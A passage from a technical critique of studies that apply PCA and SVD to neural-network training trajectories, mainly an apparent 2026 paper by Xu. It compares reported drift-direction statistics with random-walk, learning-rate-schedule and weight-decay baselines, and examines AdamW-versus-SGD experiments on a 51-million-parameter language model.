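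The dot products of the walk then become √(min(s, t)/max(s, t)). Writing f(t) = g(t)/√t turns the eigenvalue equation into

λg″ = −g/t, with g(0) = 0 and g′(1) = 0

The solution is g = √t J₁(2√(t/λ)), and its slope is proportional to J₀(2√(t/λ)). J₀ and J₁ are Bessel functions, which oscillate like sine waves but with shrinking height. The slope vanishes at t = 1 only if 2/√λ is a zero of J₀. Calling these zeros j₁ = 2.405, j₂ = 5.520, j₃ = 8.654 and so on, component k has a share of

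4/j_k²

or 69.2%, 13.1% and 5.3%. The diagonal entries are all 1, so no further division is necessary.

Barczy and Iglói (2010), in *Karhunen–Loève expansions of α-Wiener bridges*, find the same spectrum for a different process, a random walk pulled toward zero more strongly as it nears its end. When their parameter α is ½, the component variances are 1/j_k². They also give a new proof of Rayleigh's result on sums of this kind. For J₀, the 1/j_k² add up to ¼, so the shares above add up to 1.

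| Version of PCA | Dot product of rows s and t | Share of component k | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentered | min(s, t) | 8/(π²(2k − 1)²) | 81.1% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Row-normalized, uncentered | √(min/max) | 4/j_k² | 69.2% | 13.1% | 5.3% |
| Centered | min(s, t), averages removed | 6/(π²k²) | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% |
| Uncentered, on the steps instead of the displacements | 0 unless s = t | 1/T | 2% | 2% | 2% |

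*Scores of a random walk with equal steps. The first three rows are long-walk limits, and the last row is for T = 50.*

Row normalization lowers the random-walk baseline by twelve points but can't remove it, because dividing each row by its length doesn't change the cosines between rows. At T = 50, the normalized baseline's exact first share is 69.9%, about one to two points below the 71% to 72% that Xu reports for whole runs.

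Applying PCA to the steps, as in the last row of the table, removes the overlap altogether. In the worked case, split into fifty updates of 200 steps, the drift then raises the first component's share from a baseline of 2.0% to 3.9%, which is still small but nearly double.

### Testing a direction on the updates that defined it

To measure how strongly each update points along a direction v obtained from the same run, Xu takes the difference between consecutive checkpoints, 200 steps apart, and computes its cosine with v. This test is circular because v is a weighted sum of displacements, and each displacement is a sum of the same updates.

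The size of the effect follows from the formula for v. Step i occurs in every displacement from x(i) onward, and its dot product with v is therefore the sum of e(t)/√λ₁ over all t ≥ i. For uncentered PCA, e(t) is approximately √(2/T) sin(πt/2T) and √λ₁ is 2T/π, which gives

uᵢ · v ≈ √(2/T) cos(πi/2T)

With fifty checkpoints, the cosine starts at 0.20, falls to 0.14 halfway through and reaches zero at the end. The average is 0.13, and all the values have the same sign. In 3.1 million dimensions, that average is nearly 300 times the noise floor, which is the typical size of the cosine for a fresh random vector.

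Other versions of PCA change the shape of this curve. Row normalization gives J₀(j₁√(i/T))/(0.519√T), which for T = 50 starts near 0.27 and also falls to zero. Centering gives an arch that rises from zero to 0.20 in the middle of the run and returns to zero. In every version, the squares of the T cosines add up to exactly 1, even if the steps have different lengths, because v lies in the space that the T perpendicular steps span. The root-mean-square cosine of a directionless walk is therefore 1/√T, or 0.14 for fifty updates. A sum of squares well above 1 would mean that the updates are not perpendicular.

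These formulas depend on the number of checkpoints but not on the number of parameters. Saving only ten checkpoints of the same walk raises the largest cosine from 0.20 to about 0.45.

If new gradients align with the measured direction only at the noise floor while saved updates align far above it, that pattern alone is not evidence of a dominant direction. Xu's early alignments of 0.15 to 0.32 partly overlap the range that circularity alone produces, but the highest values exceed it.

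Overlap also inflates estimates of how stable a direction is. Suppose the experimenter computes a first component from ten neighboring displacements, moves the window along by one checkpoint and computes it again. The first component of such a window is close to the average of its ten displacements. If the window begins after w steps of a random walk, the averages of two adjacent windows have a cosine of

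(w + 4.3)/√((w + 3.85)(w + 4.85))

which is 0.996 at w = 5 and 0.999 at w = 40. Near-perfect agreement between adjacent windows is what a random walk gives. Two stretches of a run with no updates in common, each measured from its own starting point, make a fairer comparison, and there the random-walk value is the noise floor.

### Rolling-window SVD

A direction computed over the whole run can't show when it formed. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, instead applies the singular value decomposition to the last W updates and repeats this as the window advances. If δᵢ is the difference between two consecutive checkpoints, the calculation needs only the W-by-W matrix

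Gᵢⱼ = δᵢ · δⱼ

whose eigenvalues are σ₁² ≥ … ≥ σ_W². With checkpoints every 200 steps and W = 10, each window covers 2,000 steps and the matrix has ten rows. An experimenter can compute the dot products of all pairs of updates once and cut every window of any size from that one table.

The method then finds the largest ratio between consecutive singular values, σ_k/σ_{k+1}. Xu interprets its position as the boundary between k directions of coherent motion and noise. No update in a window includes another, so this measure avoids the overlap that inflates trajectory PCA. For ten perpendicular updates of equal length, G has equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every ratio is 1. In more than 100 million dimensions, chance moves the ratios only very slightly from 1.

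However, that baseline applies only when the updates are equally long. If they are perpendicular but have lengths ℓ₁, …, ℓ_W, then G is diagonal with entries ℓᵢ², and the singular values are the lengths in descending order. Each "direction" is then one of the updates. Suppose two updates out of ten are 75% longer than the rest. The largest ratio is then σ₂/σ₃ = 1.75, which is the average peak that Xu reports for a small language model. The method would identify two coherent directions even though all ten updates are perpendicular.

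In practice, updates differ in length because the learning rate changes. On a cosine schedule without warmup, the learning rate falls by a factor of 2.4 between 50% and 70% of the way through training, and the singular values of noise updates would spread by about the same factor.

A shared direction and unequal update lengths can produce the same ratios. If ten updates have equal lengths and every pair has a cosine of ρ, then G has one eigenvalue of 1 + 9ρ and nine of 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the first ratio is √(1.9/0.9) = 1.45. A single update 45% longer than the other nine gives the same ratio when the updates share no direction. Dividing each update by its length before computing G separates the two cases, because G then contains only the cosines.

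Even the normalized baseline is not exactly 1, because momentum carries some of each window's gradients into the next. If gradients are independent and β₁ = 0.9, adjacent 200-step updates have a cosine of about 0.025. This is more than fifty times the noise floor in 3.1 million dimensions, but it raises the ratios by less than 1%.

Xu also checks whether the boundary is real by computing the ratios separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered updates in each window. In a model with 124 million parameters, the two halves put the boundary in the same place in 84% of windows. But if step lengths change smoothly over time, both halves have the same pattern of lengths. The check shows that the boundary's position is reproducible, but showing that the halves share the same directions would require comparing the directions themselves.

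### Displacement divided by path length

A simpler measure avoids choosing any direction. Divide the length of the net displacement by the total length of the path:

‖θ(T) − θ(0)‖ / (‖u₁‖ + … + ‖u_T‖)

A straight path scores 1. A random walk of T equal steps scores √T/T = 1/√T, or about 0.14 for fifty updates. If the updates have unequal lengths ℓᵢ, the random-walk score becomes √(Σℓᵢ²)/Σℓᵢ, which is somewhat higher.

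In the worked case, the net displacement is 141 and the fifty 200-step updates, each about 14.3 long, have a total length of 714. The score is therefore 141/714 = 0.20, against a random-walk baseline of 0.14. The same run scores 0.014 when measured over its 10,000 individual steps, against a baseline of 0.010. Both scores are about 1.4 times their baselines, but the raw score depends so heavily on checkpoint spacing that scores from runs with different spacing aren't comparable. A score below the baseline means that something pulled the parameters back, such as weight decay or the walls of a loss valley.

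A related test is to plot displacement against time on logarithmic axes, where a random walk has a slope of ½ and a steady drift has a slope of 1. These values assume a constant step size. If the learning rate rises in proportion to time, as in linear warmup, and the steps grow with it, the slopes are 1.5 for a random walk and 2 for a steady drift. Displacement that accelerates early in training may therefore reflect only the warmup.

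### Random projection

All these measures need saved checkpoints, and one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 280 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Random projection saves space by replacing each update with d numbers, each of which is the dot product of the update with a random Gaussian vector, scaled by 1/√d. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this approximately preserves the distances between a fixed set of points if d is large enough. The required d grows only with the logarithm of the number of points and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The program can regenerate the random vectors from a seed instead of storing them.

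Projection introduces an error of about 1/√d in the cosine of two perpendicular vectors and a relative error of about 1/√(2d) in the length of each. For the ratio of two independent lengths, this implies an average error of about 0.8/√d. Xu measured how much projection changed σ₂/σ₃ for windows of ten updates. The average error was 7.4% at d = 100, where the formula gives 8.0%, and 2.5% at d = 1,000, which matches the formula. The worst case at d = 100 was 20.2%. Xu recommends d = 10W, which would mean storing about 200 numbers per checkpoint for the 70-billion-parameter model with a window of twenty.

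Projection also changes the baselines. If only the projected vectors are kept, the noise floor depends on d. At d = 100, the mean absolute cosine of unrelated vectors rises to 0.08, which would hide most of the alignments discussed so far. Projection also spreads out the singular values. For W = 10 unrelated updates of unit length, random-matrix theory predicts singular values between about 1 − √(W/d) and 1 + √(W/d), or 0.68 to 1.32 at d = 100. The average ratio between consecutive singular values is then around 1.07 even without any signal, compared with almost exactly 1 in the full parameter space. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein projected ResNet-50 to 30,000 dimensions, which keeps the noise floor at 0.005.

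### Baselines that match the run

The formulas so far assume equal steps and nothing pulling the walk back. For unequal steps, min(s, t) becomes min(V(s), V(t)), where V(t) is the sum of the squared step lengths up to checkpoint t. If the step lengths follow a cosine decay to zero, the uncentered first-component share is about 90%, nine percentage points higher than for equal steps, because the late checkpoints hardly move and their displacements are nearly identical. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps produced curves much like those of both their models over the whole of training.

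Weight decay, by contrast, lowers the share. The same paper also analyzes a walk that moves a fraction α of the way back to the origin at every step. Starting at the origin, it behaves like a free random walk for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. After that it stays at a roughly constant distance from the origin, and the component shares become more equal. For AdamW, α is the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.5, the change comes after about 1,000 steps, so a run of 10,000 steps could score well below 81% on noise alone. But training doesn't start at the origin, and the decay of the initial weights adds a straight-line displacement, which raises the share again.

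If the pull is stronger in some directions than others, the walk spreads farthest where the pull is weakest. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein conclude that a relatively small number of low-curvature directions will eventually dominate the PCA of such a walk. The river-valley theory also predicts movement along flat directions, so a dominant component in those directions could come from either a river or confined noise.

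No single formula covers all these effects, so the safest baseline is a simulation. It starts from the run's initial weights and uses the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay, but replaces the gradient part of each update with a random vector of the same norm. Its checkpoints are saved at the same steps and analyzed in the same way. The simulation can have far fewer dimensions than the network, as long as the dimensions greatly outnumber the steps and the initial weights keep the same norm relative to the updates.

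Another option is to flip the sign of each recorded update at random before adding them up. This preserves the updates' lengths and any axis they share, and removes only the consistency of sign that lets a drift accumulate. The calculation requires just the table of dot products, because applying signs to updates i and j multiplies Gᵢⱼ by both signs.

### Estimating on one set of batches and testing on another

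A simulation shows how large the circular effect is, and estimating the direction from updates not used in the test removes the effect. The experimenter can start two copies of a network from the same checkpoint and train them on separate batches in independent random orders. The experimenter then computes v from the first copy and measures its cosine with the second copy's updates. If the updates have no preferred direction, the cosine is at the noise floor, however many checkpoints the first copy supplied. Splitting one run into odd and even updates also works if the experimenter rebuilds the displacements from the odd updates alone. Otherwise, the displacement at an odd-numbered checkpoint would contain all the even updates before it.

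*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) uses a similar design on a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 9,973. At selected epochs, LeDoux returned to the weights from the start of the epoch, trained for three separately shuffled epochs from there, and averaged their gradients to estimate a direction. This estimate did not use the average gradient of the actual epoch. In the run that reshuffled its data every epoch, the part of that gradient perpendicular to the estimated direction was about 2.8 times as long as the part along it. The corresponding cosine is 0.34, roughly a thousand times the noise floor for a network of that size. Whole-epoch gradients therefore had a common direction that circularity can't explain.

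Noise in the estimated direction makes a held-out cosine too low. Some of the perpendicular part that LeDoux attributes to the order of the examples comes from estimating the direction with only three epochs. If the deviations of different epochs are independent and equally large, a perfect estimate would reduce the ratio from 2.8 to about 1.8 and raise the cosine to 0.49. A held-out cosine near the floor can therefore mean either that the direction doesn't exist or that it was poorly estimated.

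The runs being compared must also use independent batch orders. LeDoux trained one copy of the model on the same random order every epoch, and it reached 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs. A copy trained with fresh shuffles was still at 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Repeating the order evidently made some of its effects add up, so two runs that share an order may share a direction only because of that order.

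LeDoux's three reshuffled epochs contain the same examples as the epoch under test, so the common direction could still include quirks of that training set. Training the two copies on separate examples removes this possibility. The common direction would still include the effect of weight decay, because both copies start from the same weights and decay shrinks those weights toward zero. To exclude this effect, an experimenter has to log the decay part of each update during training and subtract it before estimating v.

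## What was observed in a 51-million-parameter language model

Xu's evidence for a drift direction comes from two training runs that differ only in their random seed. Both runs trained a GPT-2-type transformer with eight blocks and 51 million parameters to predict the next word or word fragment in TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. About one training sequence in ten contained a retrieval exercise instead of a story. The text paired a codeword with a value, and the model had to produce the value when the codeword appeared again. Xu scored retrieval at distances outside the training range.

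The total loss is the language loss plus λ times the retrieval loss. Xu set λ to 2 and doubled it at step 4,000 so that the two tasks would compete harder. Training used AdamW with batches of 128 sequences and a weight decay of 0.5, fifty times the common setting of 0.01. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 1,500 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to 0.0001. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 200 steps. The analysis covers 25.2 million attention and feed-forward weights, or 3.1 million per block.

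The language loss fell steadily from about 10 to 1.2. Retrieval accuracy swung between 0.40 and 0.78 in one run and between 0.20 and 0.67 in the other. The swings died down after about step 7,000, and accuracy ended below 0.20.

### Shares no higher than a random walk's

The first component accounts for 78% to 81% of the squared displacement in every block of both runs, and for 79% across all the analyzed weights together. A free random walk gives 81%. With row normalization, the first component accounts for 71.4% in one run and 71.7% in the other, and the second accounts for about 12%. The random walk gives 69.9% and about 13%, so a preferred direction is not needed to explain any of these figures.

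A random walk would also produce a direction this stable over short stretches. Xu reports cosines of 0.997 to 0.998 between the first components of adjacent ten-checkpoint windows, and a random walk gives 0.996 to 0.999 when displacements are measured from the start of training. A second version of the test, with row normalization, gives an average of 0.80. A random walk gives 0.81 when each window's displacements are measured from its own first checkpoint.

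### A baseline with the schedule and weight decay

A free random walk leaves out Xu's learning-rate schedule and strong weight decay. The schedule alone would raise the first component's share to about 89%, and the decay lowers it again. At Xu's settings, decay shrinks the contribution of the initial weights by 93% by step 10,000, and it shrinks the accumulated noise too.

Both effects fit into one formula. Suppose the gradients carry no information, so that AdamW's scaled gradient is independent noise with a mean square of 1 in every parameter. Let E(t) = exp(−ζΣη) be the fraction of the initial weights that decay has left by step t. The displacements then satisfy

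x(s) · x(t) / D = σ₀² [1 − E(s)] [1 − E(t)] + E(s) E(t) Σ η(i)²/E(i)²

where the last sum runs up to the earlier of s and t, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. The first term is the straight-line decay of the initialization, and the second is the noise. GPT-2 models usually start with σ₀ = 0.02.

The formula comes close to the distances the weights moved. Xu reports net movements of 24.9 between steps 1 and 600, 50.7 between steps 200 and 1,000, and 113.7 between steps 600 and 2,000. For gradients that carry no information, the formula gives 28, 59 and 131, about 15% more than the measured distance each time.

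| Measure | Xu's two runs | Free random walk | Noise with schedule and decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-component share, whole run | 79.1%, 79.3% | 81% | about 70% |
| The same, row-normalized | 71.4%, 71.7% | 70% | about 61% |
| Share for steps 1–4,000 | 60.0%, 59.2% | 70% | about 50% |
| Share for steps 4,000–10,000 | 81.3%, 81.7% | 70% | about 80% |
| Cosine between early and late directions | 0.323, 0.323 | 0.0002 | 0.33 |
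| Highest alignment of a 200-step update | 0.34, 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Step at which the updates reverse | about 5,100 | never | 5,500–6,000 |
| Alignment late in the run | 0.11 | near 0 | 0.09 |

*The last column uses σ₀ = 0.02 and the formula above, solved on a coarse grid of steps. The baselines for the two phases assume row normalization. The reversal and the late alignment are Xu's figures for the second seed.*

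The whole-run share in the last column depends heavily on the size of the initial weights. It would be 59% if they were zero and about 79%, which matches the measured value, if σ₀ were 0.03. The nine-point excess in the first row therefore means little unless that size is known.

### The angle between early and late training

Xu computed one direction from steps 1 to 4,000 and another from steps 4,000 to 10,000, each relative to its own starting point. The cosine between them is 0.32, an angle of about 71 degrees. Xu takes this as evidence that the drift direction turns during training, and writes in the abstract of the March 2026 version that it "reorients gradually across phases".

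However, a cosine of 0.32 is about 2,000 times the noise floor, so the two phases have a surprising amount in common. The circular effect can't explain this, because the phases share no updates.

Weight decay is enough to produce the overlap, because after step 4,000 it undoes part of the first phase's displacement. The formula gives a cosine of −0.33 at σ₀ = 0.02 and −0.23 at σ₀ = 0.03. Xu reports only the absolute value, so the predicted negative sign is still unchecked. The two seeds match to three decimal places, which also fits this explanation, because noise in so many dimensions gives almost the same dot products every time.

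Xu also describes a transition zone around step 3,500, where the movement aligns with neither direction. For windows centered on steps 1,100, 2,300 and 3,500, the alignment with the early direction is 0.83, 0.61 and 0.02. A free random walk gives about 0.82, 0.45 and 0.16. The last updates of any interval contribute little to its first component, so a similar zone would appear wherever the experimenter divided the run.

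### The sign reversal

In the second seed's first block, the 200-step updates point one way along the drift direction until about step 4,700 and the opposite way from about step 5,100. A free random walk can't produce this reversal, because its updates all point the same way along its drift direction. Xu links the reversal to the doubling of the retrieval loss at step 4,000.

The formula's updates also reverse between steps 5,500 and 6,000, even though the formula doesn't include a retrieval loss. They reverse because the learning rate η is falling. At a constant learning rate, noise and weight decay balance when each weight has a mean square of about η/(2ζ). As η falls, they balance at smaller weights, so the network moves back toward the origin and loses part of its displacement.

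Xu's fits to the position along the drift direction follow the same pattern. The position grows as the 2.07th power of time up to step 2,000, then as the 0.67th power up to step 4,000. The power is 0.12 to 0.15 from there to step 6,000 and about −0.2 afterwards, which contradicts the paper's description of the position as growing monotonically. The formula gives powers of roughly 2.1, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.3 for the same four periods. It also reproduces the sharp drop in the sideways displacement between steps 4,000 and 6,000, which Xu attributes to the doubled retrieval loss.

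The doubling may still have had an effect. The real reversal came several hundred steps earlier than the calculated one, and the retrieval loss could account for the difference. A run with λ fixed at 2 would show whether it did. A check that takes less compute is to measure, from the saved checkpoints, the cosine between the drift direction and the negated initial weights. This cosine is about 0.6 in the calculation. A much smaller value in the real runs would mean that the decay of the initialization contributed less than the formula implies.

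### What remains unexplained early in training

Over roughly the first 1,900 steps, the alignment of the 200-step updates ranges from 0.15 to 0.34 in the first seed and from 0.15 to 0.32 in the second, where it peaks near step 1,700. A peak around then is expected because the steps are longest just after the warmup, but its height is surprising. Noise, schedule and decay account for an alignment that starts near 0.10 and reaches 0.16 at the end of the warmup. Larger initial weights (σ₀ = 0.03) raise the peak only to 0.19.

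The phase-by-phase shares point to the same period. The measured share is about ten points above the calculated share in the first 4,000 steps and within two points of it in the last 6,000. The loss fell from 10.8 to 4.3 in the first 200 steps, which is also a reason to expect a consistent push early in training. These runs probably did have a real drift, but the evidence for it is the early alignment, not the large first-component share.

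It is unclear how far the result extends beyond the first block. The alignment curves come from that block, which Xu calls representative. But the signed bias that Xu sums over the checkpoints reaches 0.12 in the first block and only about 0.01 in the other seven.

### Two values for the gradient alignment

Xu mainly contrasts these updates with single-batch gradients, which seem not to point along the drift direction at all. The paper reports the gradients' alignment with that direction as about 4 × 10⁻⁴ in the caption of the main plot, but as 0.008 to 0.012 in a later passage. The noise floor for one block is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the first value is at chance level and the second is about twenty times chance.

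If the larger value is right and the sign is steady, single gradients do contain the direction. Summation alone raises a cosine of 0.01 to 0.14 over 200 steps, which is about the size of the early excess over the baseline, so little of that excess would be due to the optimizer.

If the smaller value is right, adding up raw gradients can't produce the excess of 0.16. That would take a cosine of about 0.011 per step, whereas a perfectly steady cosine of 4 × 10⁻⁴ would give only 0.006 after 200 steps. Most of the gap between gradients and updates would still come from computing the direction from the same updates, but the rest would have to come from something AdamW does to the gradients, such as rescaling each parameter.

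The paper's curvature measurements help decide between the two values. Xu estimates curvature along a direction v by averaging the squared components of 32 batch gradients along v, then divides by the same average for random directions. Apart from differences in gradient length, this ratio α measures how closely the gradients align with v, since the typical cosine between them is √(α/D).

| Checkpoint | α, first seed | Implied cosine | α, second seed | Implied cosine |
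|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (step 200) | 1.3 | 0.0002 | 1.6 | 0.0003 |
| Retrieval peak (1,800; 2,200) | 1.9 | 0.0003 | 5.9 | 0.0005 |
| After λ doubles (4,800; 4,400) | 12.4 | 0.0007 | 40.8 | 0.0013 |
| Late (9,600; 9,200) | 4.8 | 0.0004 | 8.3 | 0.0006 |

*Implied cosines for all 25.2 million weights, where chance gives 0.0002. Steps in brackets are for the first and second seed.*

A cosine of 0.01 would require an α of about 2,500, so the gradients' alignment is much closer to chance than to 0.01. At the third checkpoint, however, it is clearly above chance, which contradicts the caption's claim that the gradients stay at the noise floor throughout. The updates were most aligned around the second checkpoint, when the gradients showed almost no alignment above chance. This favors Xu's view that the optimizer matters, at least for the early excess alignment.

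The larger value may have an ordinary explanation. In a random walk of 10,000 steps, a single step has an average cosine of 0.009 with the walk's own first component. Gradients from batches the run had already trained on could show some of this alignment, but gradients from fresh batches would not.

Xu interprets the same measurements to mean that the loss stiffens along the drift direction. The squared gradient component along that direction rises about 3,400-fold during the first run and 50-fold during the second. But the component along random directions also rises, about 900-fold and 10-fold, so most of the increase comes from gradients growing in every direction.

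### Retrieval accuracy and the drift direction

To see which weight changes affect retrieval, Xu took the difference between the weights at a peak of accuracy and at the next trough. These differences have a cosine of 0.20 to 0.25 with the drift direction in the first run and 0.28 to 0.31 in the second. The squared cosines are 0.04 to 0.10, so at least 90% of the squared length of each difference is perpendicular to the drift direction. Differences from separate peak-to-trough pairs are nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines below 0.08.

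Xu concludes that language learning happens along the drift and that retrieval switches on and off in directions perpendicular to it. But any short stretch of training would give similar numbers. In a random walk, three consecutive updates that each have an alignment of 0.15 with the drift add up to a difference with an alignment of 0.26, and stretches that share no updates are perpendicular to each other. Testing the claim would require comparing the differences between peaks and troughs in retrieval accuracy with the differences between checkpoints that are equally far apart but have the same accuracy.

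Where the switching takes place also differs between the runs. With the drift direction removed, components two to six account for 15% to 22% of the squared difference in the first run and 60% to 67% in the second.

The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the size of the sideways displacement changes sign during training. In the first 4,000 steps it is 0.85 in one run and 0.76 in the other, and after step 6,000 it is −0.73 and −0.79. Both quantities start near zero and rise early in training, which would produce a positive correlation whether or not one affects the other. The later change of sign makes a fixed link between them unlikely.

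Xu then resumed the first run from step 10,000 with λ at 4 and a fresh optimizer. At the best of three learning rates, retrieval accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.78 within 1,000 steps, slightly above its peak in the original run, then fell to 0.28 by step 2,000. In the second run it peaked at only 0.36 to 0.42. Xu reports that the position along the drift direction hardly changed during the recovery. This is consistent with retrieval depending on other directions, but a short burst of training moves a network mostly perpendicular to the drift direction anyway. The quick recovery doesn't show that the network had stored the skill, because the original run reached its first peak in only 1,800 steps, most of them warmup.

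### How straight other training paths are

Both runs are Xu's own and use the same small model. Singh, He and colleagues (2025) studied other networks in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, where they averaged the cosine between every pair of checkpoints in a run. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SGD, the average is 0.76. It rises to 0.90 without momentum, 0.93 without weight decay and 0.98 without either, while test accuracy falls from 76% to 69%. For eight Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the averages range from 0.65 to 0.82 and mostly increase with size.

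These cosines compare the weights themselves, not their displacements from the start, so they also reflect whatever remains of the initialization. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, notes that two unrelated random initializations of ResNet-50 already have a cosine of 0.37, because the scale parameters in its normalization layers all start at one. Singh and colleagues also prove that in very wide networks the updates become small relative to the initial weights, so the cosines approach 1 even if the network learns new features. The larger Pythia models may therefore have high averages because their weights turned little from the initialization, not because they took a straight path.

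Measuring displacements from the initialization avoids this problem, and Singh and colleagues do compare those measurements with a random walk. For a walk with equal steps, the cosine averages 2/3 over all pairs of displacements, and the average is higher if the steps shrink. ResNet-50's learning rate dropped tenfold after 30 and again after 60 of its 90 epochs, and a random walk on that schedule averages about 0.81. Singh and colleagues subtracted a matched random walk's cosines from the measured ones and found that the SGD runs were still more directional than the walk.

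With AdamW, the averages measured from the initialization are 0.90 without weight decay, 0.86 at a decay of 0.01 and 0.81 at a decay of 0.1. The last value is no higher than a random walk's if those runs used the same learning-rate steps. The network trained with a decay of 0.1 also had the best test accuracy of the group, 75%. At a decay of 1, the average rises to 0.985, but test accuracy was only about 50%. A very straight path can therefore be a sign that weight decay influenced training more than the data did.

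The path is far less straight from one epoch to the next. For much of the ResNet-50 run, the net updates of consecutive epochs formed an obtuse angle, so each epoch partly reversed the one before. A random walk would give 90 degrees. Singh and colleagues attribute the reversals to oscillation along steep directions, which momentum and weight decay strengthen. The angles became acute right after each drop in the learning rate, as expected if oscillation is the cause. The long-run direction of the weights settled by about epoch 30, although the weights kept changing.

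Much of the later learning can happen without that movement. Singh and colleagues froze all of ResNet-50 except the normalization layers, which hold 0.18% of its parameters. Freezing from epoch 60 onward still gave an accuracy within about 2 percentage points of full training, compared with an accuracy of about 6% when they froze from the start. The weights at epoch 60 evidently contained most of what the network needed, but the experiment doesn't separate the dominant direction of the earlier movement from the rest of it.

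In a small grokking experiment, the weights hardly changed direction for about 1,500 steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance. They began to turn away from that direction as the model began to generalize and test accuracy began to rise.

Gradients look less random in work on other networks than in Xu's. *No Wrong Turns* reports that sampled gradients keep a predictable relation to the path throughout training, despite the noise from small batches. Singh and colleagues summarize the finding as a moderate, positive alignment with the direction of the final solution. This direction runs from the current weights to the end of training, so unlike Xu's, it changes at every step. The measurement is open to the same circularity as Xu's. Each step of a random walk has a positive cosine with the remaining path to the endpoint, and the cosine grows as the end approaches, so gradients from batches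 used in the run would show some alignment even without any signal.

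## Experiments that change the optimizer

If the optimizer creates the drift direction, changing the optimizer should change or remove it. Xu tested this in two experiments on the 51-million-parameter model. One replaced AdamW with versions of SGD, and the other varied β₂, the coefficient that sets how slowly AdamW's running average of squared gradients decays. Xu concludes that the drift direction comes from the optimizer and not from the loss landscape. The SGD comparison can't support that conclusion, because weight decay caused nearly all the parameter movement in the SGD runs. The β₂ sweep offers some support, but its most striking result comes from a run that diverged.

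### AdamW against SGD

All four runs used the same data, initial weights and 1,500-step warmup, and Xu clipped every gradient to a length of at most 1. Three runs lasted 4,000 steps. The fourth used Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current position, and Xu stopped it at step 2,000 because it was doing no better than ordinary momentum.

| | AdamW | SGD | SGD, momentum | SGD, Nesterov |
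|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weight decay | 0.5, decoupled | 0.5, L2 | 0.05, L2 | 0.5, decoupled |
| Final validation loss | 1.59 | 8.12 | 5.10 | 5.25 |
| Best retrieval accuracy | 0.433 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| First-component share | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Components needed for 95% | 9 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Distance moved | 113.7 | 40.2 | 54.2 | – |

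*The last three rows cover steps 600 to 2,000, with displacements measured from step 600.*

In Xu's SGD runs, motion in all but one direction disappears, so that direction accounts for all of the displacement. Xu writes in the abstract that SGD "eliminates this structure", but the structure described there is a single direction that accounts for most of the displacement. Xu recognizes this in the body of the paper and makes almost the opposite claim, that SGD fails to develop AdamW's "multi-dimensional" geometry.

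The extra dimensions aren't necessarily structure either. A long random walk with equal steps needs eight components to reach 95% of its row-normalized displacement, close to AdamW's nine. Noise with Xu's warmup and weight decay would have a first-component share of roughly 56% to 60% in this window, depending on the number of checkpoints, so AdamW's 61.5% is only slightly higher. (Nine components also require more than the seven displacements that a checkpoint every 200 steps would supply, so Xu must have saved checkpoints more often than the paper describes. A later passage gives AdamW's share over the same interval as 81%, without explaining the difference.)

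### Weight decay moved the SGD weights

A simple bound shows what drove the plain SGD run. With gradients clipped to length 1 and a learning rate of at most 0.001, the gradients can move the parameters by at most 0.001 per step, or 1.4 units in 1,400 steps. Allowing for the warmup lowers the limit to about 1.1. The reported distance is 40.2, so weight decay must have supplied nearly all of it. (The decay term can't have been clipped along with the gradient, or the total would also be below 1.4.)

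The size of the movement also fits weight decay. If the 25.2 million analyzed weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, their vector has a length of about 100. Decay shrinks this to 94 by step 600, then removes 43% of the remainder by step 2,000, which moves the weights 40 to 41 units straight toward the origin. The 100% share therefore comes from a network whose gradients have almost no effect, as in the zero-gradient case worked out earlier.

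This run also helps estimate the size of the initial weights, which the main AdamW runs left uncertain. Because the gradients contribute so little here, the distance of 40.2 implies that the initial weights have a standard deviation between 0.019 and 0.021. This makes the main runs' nine-point excess over the noise baseline harder to dismiss, although that baseline still assumes equally strong noise in every weight.

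For the momentum run, the bound is too loose to be conclusive, but the same calculation gives a similar result. In the usual implementation, momentum of 0.9 adds up past terms without averaging them, which multiplies the effect of both gradient and decay by ten. At the peak learning rate, decay shrinks the weights by 0.5% per step, ten times as fast as in the plain run. Their length would fall from about 55 at step 600 to 0.2 at step 2,000, a movement of about 55 units, compared with the reported 54.2.

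If that estimate is right, the attention and feed-forward weights were close to zero by step 2,000. A transformer block adds its output to its input, so a block with weights near zero passes its input through nearly unchanged. The network could then predict each token only from the token before it and its position. It would be unable to retrieve a value from earlier in the text, which fits an accuracy of 0.015. The Nesterov run was meant to check whether the form of weight decay mattered, but its decoupled decay also comes to 0.5% per step (0.01 × 0.5). This is consistent with its loss staying within 0.03 of the momentum run's.

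AdamW had the same initial weights and decay per step as plain SGD. By this estimate, the decay of the weights present at step 600 accounts for about 40 of AdamW's 113.7 units. Lengths of perpendicular vectors add as squares, so this is roughly an eighth of the squared distance. The rest came from the scaled gradients, either as drift or as noise.

### The check at equal loss

AdamW reached a validation loss of 1.59 by step 4,000, while SGD with momentum never got below 5.1, so their paths might differ only because the AdamW network had learned much more. Xu tried to control for this by comparing them at similar losses, but AdamW's loss fell from 10.8 to 4.3 in its first 200 steps, with no checkpoint in between. Xu therefore compared AdamW's earliest checkpoints with SGD's plateau at a loss of about 5.1 to 5.2.

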